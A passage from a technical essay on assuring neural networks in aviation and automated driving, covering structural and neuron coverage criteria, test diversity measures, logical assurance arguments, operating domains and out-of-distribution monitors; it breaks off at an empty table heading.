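(DO-178C also allows code that is deliberately switched off in a particular aircraft, if engineers can show that it won't run by accident.)

A tester could reach 100% coverage by adding a test that just switches on the maintenance mode. But this would hide the problem, because nobody would have asked why the code was there. The list of lines that did not run is much more useful than the percentage.

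### Statements, decisions and conditions

DO-178C requires more thorough coverage for software whose failure would be more serious. It uses three levels:

- **Statement coverage.** Every statement in the program runs at least once.
- **Decision coverage.** Every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, comes out both true and false. The tests also use every entry and exit point of the program.
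- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).** In addition, every condition within a decision takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

Only the most critical software needs MC/DC. The alarm's decision has the form "(A and B) or C", and four tests are enough:

| Test | A: aircraft low | B: wheels up | C: button pressed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
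| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. TTF and TFF isolate B in the same way, and TFF and TFT isolate C. MC/DC therefore needs only four tests here, half of the eight possible combinations of the three conditions. The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests are typically enough for MC/DC.

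Decision coverage needs only TTF and FTF, which makes it easier to miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer forgot to check the wheels and wrote "A or C". The program would pass both tests, but TFF would expose the error because the alarm would sound with the wheels down.

MC/DC can miss mistakes too, so full coverage doesn't replace good tests of the requirements. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", the test button would work only when the aircraft was low. This program passes all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC for it. The two programs differ only when the aircraft is high and the pilot presses the button. A tester who started from the requirement would probably try this case, since the requirement doesn't restrict the button to low altitude.

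### The argument and where it fails

Engineers can learn something from unexecuted code because of an argument like this:

1. Programmers write every piece of code to meet a requirement, and record which one.
2. Testers test every requirement.
3. A proper test of a requirement runs the code that implements it.
4. Therefore, if the tests leave some code unexecuted, either that code meets no recorded requirement or the tests of its requirement are inadequate.

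Full coverage doesn't prove that code is free of unintended functions, as the misplaced brackets show. But an unintended function often has some code of its own, like the maintenance mode, and that code shows up as a gap in coverage.

The first premise is false for a trained network, because no programmer wrote any of its neurons to meet a requirement. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error on the examples, and a single neuron may affect the output for thousands of unrelated inputs. If a neuron stays inactive throughout testing, an engineer can't trace it to a requirement or ask a programmer why it is there.

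The program that runs the network is ordinary code, and its parts trace to requirements such as "multiply these inputs by these weights". But nearly the same code runs whatever the input, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. A single image may execute all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) rejected line coverage of the network's code and introduced neuron coverage instead.

An unintended function in a network also needs no neurons of its own. Suppose a network should output 0 for every input *x* from 0 to 1, but training has produced this function:

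y = ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8)

At *x* = 1, all three neurons are active and *y* = 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, which is correct. At *x* = 0.5, all three are inactive and *y* is again 0. These two tests put every neuron in both of its states without finding a fault. But at *x* = 0.7 the output is 0.1. The error is a small bump between 0.6 and 0.8, caused by the way the neurons combine. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would find it, and this is feasible here because only four combinations can occur. A network as large as the ACAS Xu ones could have far too many to test.

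Testers of ordinary code also tend to assume that inputs running the same code succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong, break this assumption. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that these examples occur throughout the input space, however finely coverage criteria divide it. One correct answer in a small part of that space is therefore little evidence about other inputs in the same part.

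### Neuron coverage and its successors

*Neuron coverage* replaces lines of code with neurons:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, whose outputs are scaled within each layer to run from 0 to 1. A single input covers four of the six (67%) at a threshold of 0, but only one (17%) at 0.75.

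The share of neurons that a test set covers also depends on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 test images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three different networks. By contrast, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and adds that a network can still behave unusually after coverage has reached 100%.

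The case for measuring coverage in neural networks rests on an analogy with program code. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the intuition that higher coverage means the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so fewer faults are likely to remain. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the same analogy with the statements executed when a program is tested.

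Researchers responded to the ease of reaching 100% by setting harder targets. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, review more than a dozen criteria, including most of these:

| Criterion | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Produce outputs in each of *k* sections of every neuron's usual range |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push each neuron below and above its usual range |
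| Strong activation coverage | Push each neuron above its usual range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the *k* most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | Produce patterns of activity at a range of distances from those seen in training |
| Sign-sign coverage | Switch one neuron on or off while the rest of its layer stays the same, and so switch a neuron in the next layer |

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC to networks by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next as the decision. As with the alarm, a tester can check whether one switches the other. But the alarm's conditions have meanings and its requirement specifies how each should affect the outcome, whereas no requirement specifies how a neuron in one layer should affect a neuron in the next. The other criteria, however demanding, also lack a corresponding requirement.

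### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by raising coverage. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. They applied these methods to eight networks, six that classify digits or small photographs and two that steer a car, and generated 2,095 test sets containing more than 200,000 images.

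They then examined three properties of each test set: how many of its images caused the network to err, how realistic the images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread across the possible outputs. They calculated 64 correlations between each property and neuron coverage.

| Property of the test set | Strongly positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
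| Realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse, partly because it skewed them towards classes of image that naturally activate more neurons.

The experiment is strong evidence against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage. It is weaker evidence about using coverage to judge a set of real images, because every "defect" was a successful adversarial attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but do not call it useless.

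In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when developers retrain networks on generated tests. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that the networks' quality did not improve as coverage rose, and that the coverage-guided tool was less effective than a standard adversarial attack. This supports the suggestion in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that earlier tools found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that their high coverage contributed little.

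Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found little correlation between code coverage and the ability of tests to detect defects, a problem similar to the one with neuron coverage. Defenders of neuron coverage could reasonably ask why networks should meet a standard that ordinary software does not. However, DO-178C doesn't depend on such a correlation. Even if the coverage percentage predicts nothing, an engineer can investigate each unexecuted line and find out why it is there, whereas a list of inactive neurons gives the engineer nothing comparable to investigate.

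### A score that can fall as tests are added

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion that uses no thresholds and considers the neurons in a layer together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs across the tests. For a layer, it is the average absolute value of the neurons' variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In Yuan and colleagues' own experiments, NLC did better than the earlier criteria.

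Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not really a coverage criterion. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, so the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did.

Adding a test can lower the NLC score, so Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that does not raise it. But then the result depends on the order of the tests. If tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when tests with outputs of 10 and −10 are added. If the tests with 10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

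Kim and colleagues also question the evidence in its favour. Yuan and colleagues judged criteria partly by whether they gave higher scores to test sets assumed to be more diverse, but diversity differs from coverage. A diverse set may miss a part of the network that a less diverse set tests.

These are good reasons not to use NLC as a target for testing, but Kim and colleagues accept that it could help a program generate new tests, since the program only needs a score it can try to increase. They also think it may be possible to design a continuous criterion that never falls as tests are added, for instance by measuring a volume. Such a criterion would solve the mathematical problem, but neurons would still not trace to requirements.

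Some criteria are meant to give neurons a clearer role. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise them. They report that this helps to assess how varied the test inputs are in meaning. The negative results elsewhere do not refute this, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues could not get importance-driven coverage to run and left it out of their comparison. They also left out sign-sign coverage after failing to reproduce its published results. However, identifying an important neuron does not establish what it is supposed to do.

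### Measuring the variety of the tests

Engineers could at least use neuron coverage to detect when a test set is too narrow. Byun and Rayadurgam compared how well three measures do this. They used 28,000 images of each handwritten digit and calculated the coverage for each digit alone and for all ten together.

One of the measures, *manifold combination coverage*, was their own. It uses a variational autoencoder to reduce each image to eight numbers, its coordinates on the manifold, and divides the range of each number into three sections that should be equally likely. The autoencoder is trained to make each number follow a standard normal distribution, so the divisions are at about −0.43 and 0.43. Coverage is the share of the 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations of sections that contain at least one test image. The calculation is the same as for the bins of a written domain, except that the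 meanings of the eight numbers come from training and not from a person's choice.

| Measure | One digit alone | All ten digits | Association with the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 73.3–73.4% | 73.5% | 0.13 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.5–6.7% | 14.6% | 0.42 |
| Manifold combination coverage | 14.1–29.9% | 83.6% | 0.83 |

The last column gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the neurons or combinations that an image covers are associated with the digit it shows. It ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect association.

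Neuron coverage was nearly the same for a test set containing only the digit zero as for one containing all ten digits, so it would not have revealed that nine digits were missing. Manifold coverage differed clearly between the two sets. Neuron boundary coverage also rose when the other digits were added, but reached only 14.6% with the full set.

This experiment measured the diversity of the test inputs and did not measure faults. Manifold coverage depends only on those inputs, so it would be the same if the network had misclassified every digit. The highest possible score is also unclear. The 60,000 images in the standard MNIST training set filled 88.8% of the combinations, and some of the roughly 735 empty ones may not correspond to any recognisable digit. The choice of three sections was also arbitrary.

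Kim and colleagues later took a similar approach with input domain coverage, a criterion that uses an autoencoder and checks combinations of its features. They write that the criterion correlates strongly with fault detection.

### Geometric diversity and faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the link between diversity and faults directly, using unaltered images. Their best measure, *geometric diversity*, also ignores the network under test. A separate image network called VGG-16 turns each test image into a list of numbers, its features. Geometric diversity is then

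G = det(V × Vᵀ)

where each row of the matrix *V* holds the features of one image. For two images, this is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two rows form. Suppose there are only two features. Images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square, so G = 1. Replace the second image with a more similar one, (0.8, 0.6), and G falls to 0.36. Two identical images give 0.

Before looking for faults, the researchers checked that geometric diversity works as a measure. They built sets of 100 images and replaced some of the images with ones from other classes, such as trucks in a set of deer. Geometric diversity rose steadily as the number of classes increased. Another measure, based on how well the images compress together, did not rise reliably and took about an hour to calculate per set.

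The researchers then had to decide what counts as a fault. If a network misclassifies 50 nearly identical images, a tester has probably found only one fault. The researchers collected all the images that a network got wrong, grouped them by their features, their true class and the network's wrong answer, and counted each group as one fault. A 12-layer network for small photographs misclassified 1,707 test images, and the method found 187 groups among them.

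To check the groups, they took each of the ten largest in turn, retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the group's images, and tested them on the remaining 15%. The 12-layer network now classified 67% of those held-out images correctly, compared with 28% of the images in other groups. For the other network, ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%. The groups therefore capture something like separate faults, but the boundaries between them are blurred.

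The main experiment used six combinations of network and dataset, covering handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and house numbers. For each combination, the researchers drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. This gave 30 comparisons per measure. They then counted how often a measure had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults found:

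| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 of 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | 0 of 30 |

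Chance alone would produce about one significant positive result in 30, so most of the coverage criteria did hardly better than chance.

Geometric diversity clearly correlated best with faults, but the correlation was not strong. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 on the digits, the clothing and the 12-layer network. Even at 0.39, diversity accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how the test sets rank by faults. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage was related to the raw number of errors, so a more diverse test set may find more kinds of error without finding more errors overall.

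It is also surprising that all 30 results were significant. If the true correlation were 0.31, about the average of those values, a sample of 60 test sets would give a significant result only about two-thirds of the time. An independent replication would be valuable, ideally with more accurate networks. The networks tested were only 83% to 88% accurate, while Byun and Rayadurgam's digit classifier reached 99.15%, and a network with few faults may behave differently.

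Another concern is that VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for grouping the errors, so a varied test set might contain more groups of errors only because it contains more groups of images overall. To check this, the researchers grouped all the images for two of the networks, including those the network got right. Test sets that contained more of these general groups did not contain more faults. This makes the explanation less likely, but a stronger check would count faults using a different set of features.

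Geometric diversity isn't a coverage criterion by Kim and colleagues' standards either. A single image with features (1, 0) scores 1, and adding the image (0.8, 0.6) reduces the score to 0.36. Engineers can use geometric diversity to choose between test sets of the same size, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, but not to decide when they have tested enough. They can calculate it before running the network, even if a supplier won't let them see inside.

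### Finding functions nobody asked for

Structural coverage still works for the ordinary code around a network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats the code that prepares a model's inputs and processes its outputs as part of the machine-learning component. An unexplained branch in that code may be an unintended function, as in any other program.

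For the network itself, the most complete solution is a specification that defines the correct output for every input. Unintended functions then need no separate search, because each one also produces a wrong output. The Safety Nets used in collision avoidance achieve this on their grid by comparing every entry with the table. In the small network with the bump, a verifier could find the bump immediately by checking whether *y* ever exceeds 0.05, but someone has to state that limit first. Coverage of program code, by contrast, can expose a maintenance mode that nobody thought to forbid.

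Goodloe therefore recommends using machine learning where engineers can write *actionable specifications*, which are precise enough to turn into program logic and to check. Collision avoidance qualifies, and managing an aircraft's fuel may too. He concludes that testing cannot currently show that object-recognition systems are free of unintended behaviour, because engineers have neither actionable specifications nor good coverage measures for them. Recent evidence on coverage gives little reason to doubt this conclusion.

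Agogino and colleagues begin to develop a replacement. Their report, written to inform American regulators, covers networks trained in advance that don't change in service. Its list of evidence includes how well the model's input space and the data cover the requirements, traceability "where applicable", and formal methods. In effect, this shifts the tracing from neurons to inputs, much as Rabe's links between data and domain do.

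Tracing inputs in this way can find missing tests and missing requirements, as structural coverage does for code. It does much less to find unintended functions, because a network can behave incorrectly between data points even in a region that has both data and a requirement. Agogino and colleagues also ask for evidence that the component does not contribute to failures of the aircraft as a whole. This is closer to the original purpose of structural coverage, but they do not say how much evidence would be enough.

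Engineers can also search for unintended behaviour directly, without first finding a gap in coverage. Byun and Rayadurgam used autoencoders to generate new labelled images of handwritten digits. It took 300,256 images and about six minutes to find 1,000 for which their classifier's answer differed from the label. They judged 663 of these to be real errors and rejected the rest as mislabelled or too confusing even for a person. The classifier had been right on more than 99% of ordinary test images, so the search found faults that a normal test would mostly have missed. However, the search can only find faults on images that the generator can produce.

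If an unintended function remains after all this, a monitor may limit the damage. Goodloe gives the example of an autopilot that must stay within a fixed area. A separate program can check during flight that it does. No such program can check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because that would again require a rule for recognising one.

Two lines of research could eventually help with such tasks. Goodloe places most hope in *topological data analysis*, which looks for features of a dataset's shape, such as holes, that are unlikely to be noise. If a network ought to preserve those features, engineers could treat their preservation as a property to test or prove. He describes this as basic research, some way from industrial use. Any gaps in the data would also carry over into the analysis.

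The other possibility is to work out what the parts of a trained network do and then connect them to requirements. An inactive part would then be informative again. The bracket experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult. An engineer who had traced the nesting requirement to the components that seemed to track nesting would have been wrong about what some of them contributed.

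## Combining the two kinds of description in an assurance argument

Nobody can yet say what every part of a trained network is for, so engineers who want to put one into service have to argue from several kinds of evidence at once. An *assurance argument*, as SCSC (2022), the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes it, makes a claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating domain, and supports it with reasoning and evidence. For a pedestrian detector in a car, the argument usually rests on five claims:

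| Claim | Specification that supplies the evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The car operates only inside its written domain | Rule: limits on measurable conditions | A condition nobody listed, or a sensor that misreads one |
| The data represent that domain | Both: the rule defines the combinations and the examples fill them | Empty combinations, or the wrong proportions |
| The detector performs well on the data | Examples: images with labels | Wrong labels, or a test set that developers have reused |
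| It performs about as well on images nobody collected | Mostly examples, with any rules that engineers have proved | Test images that depend on one another, or conditions that change |
| The rest of the car copes with the remaining errors | Rule: requirements on braking, fallback and the operator | Errors that nothing detects, or that leave too little time |

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. If each of the five claims has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is at least 75%, because the doubts add up to 25%. If the doubts are independent, the probability is about 77%. Either figure supports the conclusion only if the five claims together are enough to establish it.

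The claims in the table probably aren't enough for a safety argument. They don't include the premise that the program in the car behaves like the network the developers tested. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on much more limited ones, which can introduce subtle differences. The table also has no premise linking a good score on the data to safety. People easily overlook missing premises like these when they write an argument in ordinary language.

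### Translating the argument into logic

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote a small argument as formulas and checked it with a theorem prover to look for missing premises. Their example is a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian in an image. Developers usually score such a box by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover.

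This score can rank a dangerous box above a safe one. Suppose the labelled box is 10 pixels wide and 20 high. A prediction that covers only its left 8 columns scores 0.8, but a car that treats everything outside the predicted box as free road could hit the part of the pedestrian in the other 2 columns. A prediction 20 pixels wide and 25 high that contains the whole label scores only 0.4, but a car that stays out of that box will not hit the pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the labelled one.

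They then add a step that enlarges every predicted box. For each training image, a program calculates how much a box would have to grow to contain its label. In the example above, the narrow box would have to become 1.5 times as wide, if it grows equally on both sides. The program stores the largest width and height ratios it finds, 1.9 and 1.2 in the paper's illustration, and applies them to every box predicted in operation. Each box then has 2.28 times its original area, so the car might brake for people who are safely on the pavement.

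The first version of the argument had two premises and a goal:

- **E1.** The training data are a faithful approximation of the operational design domain (ODD).
- **E2.** On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.
- **G1.** Throughout the ODD, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians.

This sounds reasonable, but the goal does not follow. E2 is about labels and G1 is about people. If an annotator drew a box that cut off a pedestrian's arm, the enlarged box could cover the label and miss the arm. The argument needs two more premises:

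- **E3.** On the training data, every label covers the pedestrian it marks.
- **E4.** If A covers B, and B covers C, then A covers C.

The proof starts with the training data, where the enlarged boxes cover the labels (E2) and the labels cover the pedestrians (E3), so the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians (E4). E1 then extends this result to the whole ODD.

E4 is a fact of geometry, but E3 is an empirical claim, and the errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in well-known test sets show that it can be false. Cheng and colleagues also use E3 to criticise a common way of quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Some engineers assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the degrees using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Given complete confidence in E1 and E2, this method could give complete confidence in G1, even though G1 doesn't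 follow from them. They conclude that the combined figure is only an upper bound. The bound applies to how much support the argument gives, since the boxes might cover every pedestrian even if the argument for this is faulty.

### How faithful the data would have to be

The theorem prover also needed a formula for "faithful approximation". Cheng and colleagues wrote E1 as follows, where DNN(*d*) is the network's output for image *d*:

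for all B, F₁ and F₂: [∀d: Training(d) → B(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))] → [∀d: ODD(d) → B(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))]

In words, for any test *B* that compares something calculated from the network's output with something calculated from the image, if every training image passes, then every image in the ODD passes too. In the proof, *B* is "covers", F₁ enlarges the boxes and F₂ finds the pedestrians' true positions.

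Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong and use it to keep the example simple. It is even stronger if read literally, because the formula allows any test, including "this is one of the training images", which ignores the network's output. Every training image passes that test, so by E1 every image in the ODD must also be a training image. E1 is therefore true only if the data are a complete list of the domain, like the collision-avoidance table, and then the argument has no unseen cases to cover.

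For a camera, then, the proof is valid but one of its premises is false. The exercise was still worthwhile because it exposed the missing claim about labels and showed how much the argument depended on the words "faithful approximation". Cheng and colleagues mention a more realistic reading, in which the data support only a bound on the error rate, and they list a weaker E1 with measurable evidence as future work.

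One such version uses the same rank argument that sets the threshold in the kernel method for ODDs. Suppose an engineer takes the largest width ratio from 999 images that the network was not trained on. If the next image comes from the same source in the same way, the chance that it needs a larger ratio is at most 1 in 1,000. The same applies to height, so the chance that the enlarged boxes are too small in width or height is at most 1 in 500. The engineer uses held-out images because the network probably draws better boxes on its training images. A pedestrian with no box counts as needing an infinite ratio, so one such case among the 999 would make the method useless.

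This premise is believable, but it supports a much weaker goal. The formula for G1 has to change from "every image in the ODD" to "all but a small share of images from this source", and the engineer still has to show that the source matches the written domain.

### The domain a network has in effect learned

The chain holds only if a domain described in human terms is a good guide to where the network works. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that it often isn't. People divide driving conditions by weather, road layout and the presence of other road users, while a network receives arrays of numbers and may succeed or fail in conditions that don't match those categories. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are not necessarily hard for the network, and vice versa. In one of their examples, an object detector identified a painting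 on the side of a building as a bus, on a street that any written domain for city driving would include.

They accept that a description in human terms works well for conventional machines. Engineers can design a part for a known temperature range, a simple sensor can check that the temperature stays within it, and a human operator understands the limits in much the same way as the designers did. None of this holds for a network that operates without supervision. In their view, more detailed domains, more edge cases and more training data would at best close a few more gaps, and at worst create false confidence by making the safety case look more thorough while the mismatch remained.

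Under one proposal, engineers would start with the human description, train the network, and then examine it to find out where it works. They would use the gaps they find to plan safeguards and build better monitors. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it.

The argument depends on whether people can describe a network's gaps in words once they have found them. The bus is clearly a gap they can describe, and the engineer can improve the written domain by adding "pictures of vehicles on walls" to the taxonomy. But no taxonomy can include a gap that is a scattered set of pixel patterns with nothing recognisable in common, and adversarial examples suggest that such gaps exist.

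Ryan and McDermid's other example is also mixed evidence. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time, which fits their account of a network that divides up the world differently from people. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. That omission was in the human description, and a better description could have corrected it.

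Some tasks also require a description in human terms. An operator has to decide before a journey whether the car may make it, and can follow the rule "not on ice" but not a limit on one of the network's internal numbers. Hazard analysis works backwards from a collision to causes that people must be able to name, such as rain or a low sun. A written limit also makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because people can check whether the manufacturer had approved the conditions in which the car was driving. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants accountability to stay with a system's designers and developers.

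To keep these benefits, Ryan and McDermid translate the network's gaps back into an approximate description of the real world that safety engineers can use. They call this translation a substantial challenge. Retraining is another, because a new version of the network may have gaps in different places. The experiments on underspecification make this concern credible. A network's domain also can't be defined without human judgments, such as the decision that the painting is not a bus.

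They are unsure how feasible the approach would be, and the paper reports no trial of it. The paper makes a good case that engineers should not assume a written domain describes what the network can do, but it doesn't yet offer a replacement.

### Three traffic signs

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the mismatch more precisely. They distinguish the written ODD from the part of it that the model covers, and then mark places inside the covered part where the model is still wrong. Their examples involve a traffic-sign detector for the European market:

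- A Chinese sign is outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but it appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it.
- Another European sign is in the data, but the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign.

Each sign defeats a different claim in the chain. The Chinese sign means that the car has left its written domain, the rare sign means that the data do not represent the domain, and the unlearned sign means that the detector performs badly on part of the data despite a good average. More images would help with the rare sign but might not help with the unlearned one, since the network failed to learn it from the images it already had.

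### Checking conditions and checking inputs

Two kinds of monitor can look for these problems while the system operates. The simpler kind checks conditions against the written rule. If the rule requires at least 50 m of visibility and the sensor measures 40 m, the car is outside its domain.

The self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied does not stop at a yes or no. It combines the measured conditions with estimates of how good the data and the model are in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each. The result is an estimate of how likely the object detector is to be right, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For example, suppose a detector is right 98% of the time in light rain and 90% in heavy rain, and the sensor data give an 80% probability that the rain is heavy. The estimate is

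0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.6%

with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, because the true figure is either 98% or 90%. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the method in a case study of the parking system, which is weaker evidence than a test on public roads would be.

The other kind of monitor is an *out-of-distribution detector*, which tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Many detectors use the scores that a network calculates for each possible label. The network normally turns these scores, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities:

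pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest detector flags an input if its highest label probability is below a cut-off. If an input's scores for three labels are 5, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 98%. For a second input with scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 51%, so a cut-off of 70% would flag the second input.

This method fails when a network is confident about something unfamiliar. Subtracting 4 from each of the first set of scores gives 1, −3 and −4, and the highest probability is still 98%, although the network has responded much more weakly. The *energy score* keeps the information that the probabilities discard:

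E = −ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The score is −5.02 for the strong response and −1.02 for the weak one, so a cut-off between them would flag only the weak one. Hodge and colleagues report that this score corresponds to how densely the training data lie around an input. Like the density descriptions of a domain, it therefore has a boundary that depends on examples and a cut-off.

Other detectors reconstruct the input and measure the error, or fit a boundary around the network's internal numbers. Hodge and colleagues group detectors by whether they are part of the network they monitor. A *filter* is part of the network, which is efficient, but a fault in the network can also affect the detector. A *wrapper* is a separate program that provides an independent check, but it needs extra computation and is often tied to one model.

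Their review does not identify a best detector. In one comparison they cite, no method of scoring a network's output did best on every dataset and model, although the simple highest-probability method did best overall. In another, 20 detectors performed clearly worse on networks trained with unreliable labels, and many could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. Hodge and colleagues also consider common approximations to Bayesian statistics, such as averaging several networks, inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

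They want the requirements for a detector to include numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated rate of detection. These limits must be strict. At 30 images a second, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. If it also caught 95% of unfamiliar images, and one image in 1,000 was unfamiliar, only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. The car could wait for ten alarms in a row before responding, but that would take a third of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 4.5 metres. Successive images also resemble one another, so all ten alarms might have the same harmless cause. Ryan and McDermid also ask how long a system can tolerate being outside its real domain.

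### An overturned lorry and an icy road

The two kinds of monitor can disagree because they check different specifications. For example, a car's domain might be city streets in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, with a road surface above 3°C. On a clear, dry morning, the car encounters a lorry lying on its side with its underside facing the camera. Every attribute in the domain definition has a permitted value, so the rule-based check passes. The training data contain thousands of upright lorries but no overturned ones, so an out-of-distribution detector should raise an alarm.

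The detector correctly flags the overturned lorry, because the network may not recognise it. But a new advertisement on the side of a bus might trigger the same alarm, so the car needs a response it can use often, such as slowing down and relying more on radar. Engineers can examine the recorded image later and decide what was missing. For the lorry, they probably need to collect more data rather than narrow the domain, because no one can guarantee that a city street will never contain an overturned lorry.

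On a winter morning, the same car drives down a familiar street that is now icy. The ice looks like the slight dampness in many of the training images, so the out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to raise an alarm. The network correctly identifies every car and pedestrian. However, with typical coefficients of friction of 0.7 for dry tarmac and 0.1 for ice, a car braking from 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop on the dry road and 92 metres on the ice.

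Only the temperature rule reveals this danger. A better image detector would not help if ice and water looked the same to the camera. The rule exists because tyres grip poorly on ice, not because of how the network works. This is a strong reason to keep the domain defined in human terms, even if Ryan and McDermid are right about what networks learn.

The rule-based check can also fail, for example by misreading the units of its input. Hodge and colleagues list causes of unfamiliar data, including a software module that assumes a temperature is in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. If the road is at 25°F, about −4°C, and the check reads the number as 25°C, it will treat an icy road as warm.

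Using both monitors catches more problems, but they can still miss some. The written domain permits the European sign that the model never learned, and the sign is common in the data, so both monitors might miss it. Hodge and colleagues note that engineers can design a wrapper to look for familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. Engineers would need examples of those errors to train it.

An alarm also has to trigger a useful response. Hodge and colleagues list options such as asking a human to intervene, switching to a safe mode with reduced performance, and retraining the model. They add that the monitor should distinguish between causes, because a blurred road sign may need a different response from a sign that nobody has seen before. The monitor also has to detect both sudden and gradual changes, since a warehouse robot can lose its lighting in an instant, while the crops around a farm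 robot change over weeks. In Tempe, the system did not warn the safety driver, who was distracted, so the human fallback failed as well.

### What guidance requires in late 2026

Guidance on machine learning now generally requires both written requirements and evidence about data. The documents below differ in status, and none is yet a complete, settled route to approval.

| Guidance | Status in late 2026 | Written requirements | Data |
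|---|---|---|---|
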